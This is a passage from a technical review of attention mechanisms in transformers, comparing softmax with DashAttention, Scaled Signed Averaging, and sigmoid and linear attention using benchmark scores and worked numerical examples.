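The researchers adapted existing softmax models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by training them further on texts of 16,000 tokens. On RULER at that length, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.3 with full softmax attention and 83.6 with DashAttention, which used blocks of 32 tokens at test time and skipped about three quarters of the context. Two methods with a fixed budget, InfLLMv2 and NSA, scored 78.9 and 55.0. With blocks of 64 tokens, DashAttention scored 79.4, about level with InfLLMv2. In speed tests with blocks of 64, it was up to 3.4 times as fast as a standard implementation of full attention.

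The accuracy tests use inputs of the training length, so they don't measure how well DashAttention handles longer ones. Models trained with DashAttention but tested with ordinary softmax over all tokens scored 1.4 to 3.8 points higher on RULER than models trained and tested with softmax. These tests didn't use DashAttention's zeros, so the gain must come from what the models learned in training. With only 50 questions per task, the smaller differences could be chance.

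### A power in place of the exponential

Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA) replaces e^z with

(1 + bz)^p for positive scores, and (1 + b|z|)^(−p) for negative ones

and then divides by the sum, as softmax does. The parameters b (above 0) and p (at least 1) are learnable, so each head can adjust how strongly it favours high scores. The table compares SSA at b = 1 and p = 2 with softmax as all the scores grow.

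| Scores | Softmax weights | SSA weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 |
| (6, 3, 0) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 0.74, 0.24, 0.02 |
| (18, 9, 0) | 0.9999, 0.0001, 0.00000002 | 0.78, 0.22, 0.002 |

The SSA weights approach 0.8, 0.2 and 0. In general, *SSA* shows that when positive scores grow in proportion, each token's weight approaches its original score raised to the power p, divided by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The token with the second-highest score therefore keeps some of the weight at any scale.

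If only one score grows, SSA also eventually puts almost all the weight on that token, but much more slowly than softmax. Among 40 tokens, if 39 score 1 and the other scores 10, the 39 together get 56% of the weight under SSA, compared with 0.5% under softmax. Their share under SSA falls to 26% when the other token scores 20 and 3% when it scores 70.

This gentler response has two drawbacks. A token that leads by 5 gets 148 times the weight of each competitor under softmax, but only 36 times under SSA if the competitors score 0. Among 1,024 tokens, its weight is 0.13 under softmax and 0.03 under SSA. SSA's weights also depend on the size of the scores, not just their differences. Softmax gives the scores (102, 101, 100) the same weights as (2, 1, 0), but SSA weights the three larger scores almost evenly.

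#### Results on lists and straight lines

The researchers trained 12-layer transformers with each function on the two tasks where softmax had done poorly with large numbers. In the list task, where a model decides whether every number or at least one number is positive, the SSA model made fewer errors over a wider range of list lengths and number sizes. In the straight-line task, it had lower errors when the coefficients were larger than in training. Both results appear as charts, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

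SSA may help on longer lists because it resists concentration, and a longer list of widely varying numbers is more likely to contain an extreme one. The gain probably doesn't come from less flattening, because SSA should flatten sooner than softmax at the same scores, and softmax already handled longer lists of familiar numbers.

SSA still made large errors when both the inputs and the functions differed strongly from those in training. The researchers suggest this is because attention, whatever function replaces softmax, tends to treat a token with a large vector as relevant, even when the vector's size has nothing to do with the task.

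#### Results on text

They also trained two language models with 114 million parameters, identical except for the attention function. SSA reached a lower perplexity than softmax on both web text (19.73 versus 21.86) and Wikipedia (22.07 versus 24.58). It also scored higher on all the benchmarks.

The softmax baseline looks weak, however. It got 37.8% on yes-or-no questions and 25.5% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. One possible cause is early stopping. The researchers report training on 10 billion tokens for 22,000 steps, but at their stated 131,000 tokens per step, that is only 2.9 billion tokens. If the smaller number is correct, the models stopped less than a third of the way through the planned schedule, and SSA's advantage may come from faster early learning and shrink with more training.

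A second trial used small models trained to fill in missing words in speech addressed to children. SSA beat softmax on 11 of 12 grammar tests with p fixed at 1.5, and on 8 of 12 with p fixed at 2. Neither text experiment deliberately enlarged token vectors or used inputs longer than those in training. The two experiments show that a power can replace the exponential on ordinary text in models of at most 114 million parameters.

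### Why SSA can help where other replacements failed

The gains on straight lines seem to conflict with the null results for other attention functions under larger coefficients. *SSA* also reports these null results. It tested sparsemax, entmax, linear attention, CosFormer, fixed and learned temperatures, and models in which half the heads averaged all tokens. Softmax had a lower error than all of them at each σ from 2 to 10. At σ = 5, its error was 1.62, while the others ranged from 2.78 to 7.37.

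None of these functions both grows slowly and keeps the weights summing to 1, as SSA does. Sparsemax gives all the weight to one token once its score is 1 above the next highest, so it concentrates earlier than softmax. A fixed temperature delays concentration, but a network can undo this in training by learning larger scores. Linear attention doesn't concentrate, but the size of the scores still affects its output. Neither the table of null results nor the ablation by Naim and colleagues includes SSA, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

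It is unclear why SSA helped. The straight-line comparison enlarged only the coefficients, and larger coefficients may not concentrate attention at all. The researchers published no attention weights for the SSA models, so the gain could come from a different solution learned in training. Measuring the effective context size of the SSA and softmax models on the same prompts would separate these explanations. SSA also doesn't remove the limits from the normalisation layers, which is consistent with its remaining errors.

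### Weights that don't sum to one

Attention flattens partly because softmax makes tokens share a fixed total weight. Sigmoid attention removes this constraint and gives each token the weight 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which depends only on its own score z. Unlike softmax, it lets a head give every token almost no weight when none is relevant.

Suppose that under sigmoid attention the relevant token scores 5 and all the others score −5. The relevant token's weight is 0.993 at every length, and each of the others gets 0.0067. But 1,023 irrelevant tokens have a combined weight of 6.8, and 16,383 have 110. The relevant token's share of the total is 13% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, the same as under softmax with a lead of 5. Sigmoid attention keeps the relevant token's contribution the same size, but the sum of the irrelevant contributions grows with length. If a normalisation layer then rescales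 the output to a standard size, the relevant contribution shrinks again.

Large scores cause fewer problems, because one token's score doesn't reduce another token's weight. Scores of 18 and 9 both give weights of almost exactly 1, so the head keeps both tokens. But it can no longer give the better one noticeably more weight, which a task such as maximum-finding requires.

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, often divided by the number of tokens. Tripling every score triples every weight, so the balance between tokens stays the same but the output grows. If the queries, keys and values all triple, the output becomes 27 times as large. Linear attention also suppresses low scores only weakly, which is why the copying model without softmax failed at unfamiliar distances. In the straight-line comparison in *SSA*, linear attention had nearly the same error as softmax at σ =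 1 (0.0001 against 0.00008) but almost four times the error at σ = 4 (1.56 against 0.42).
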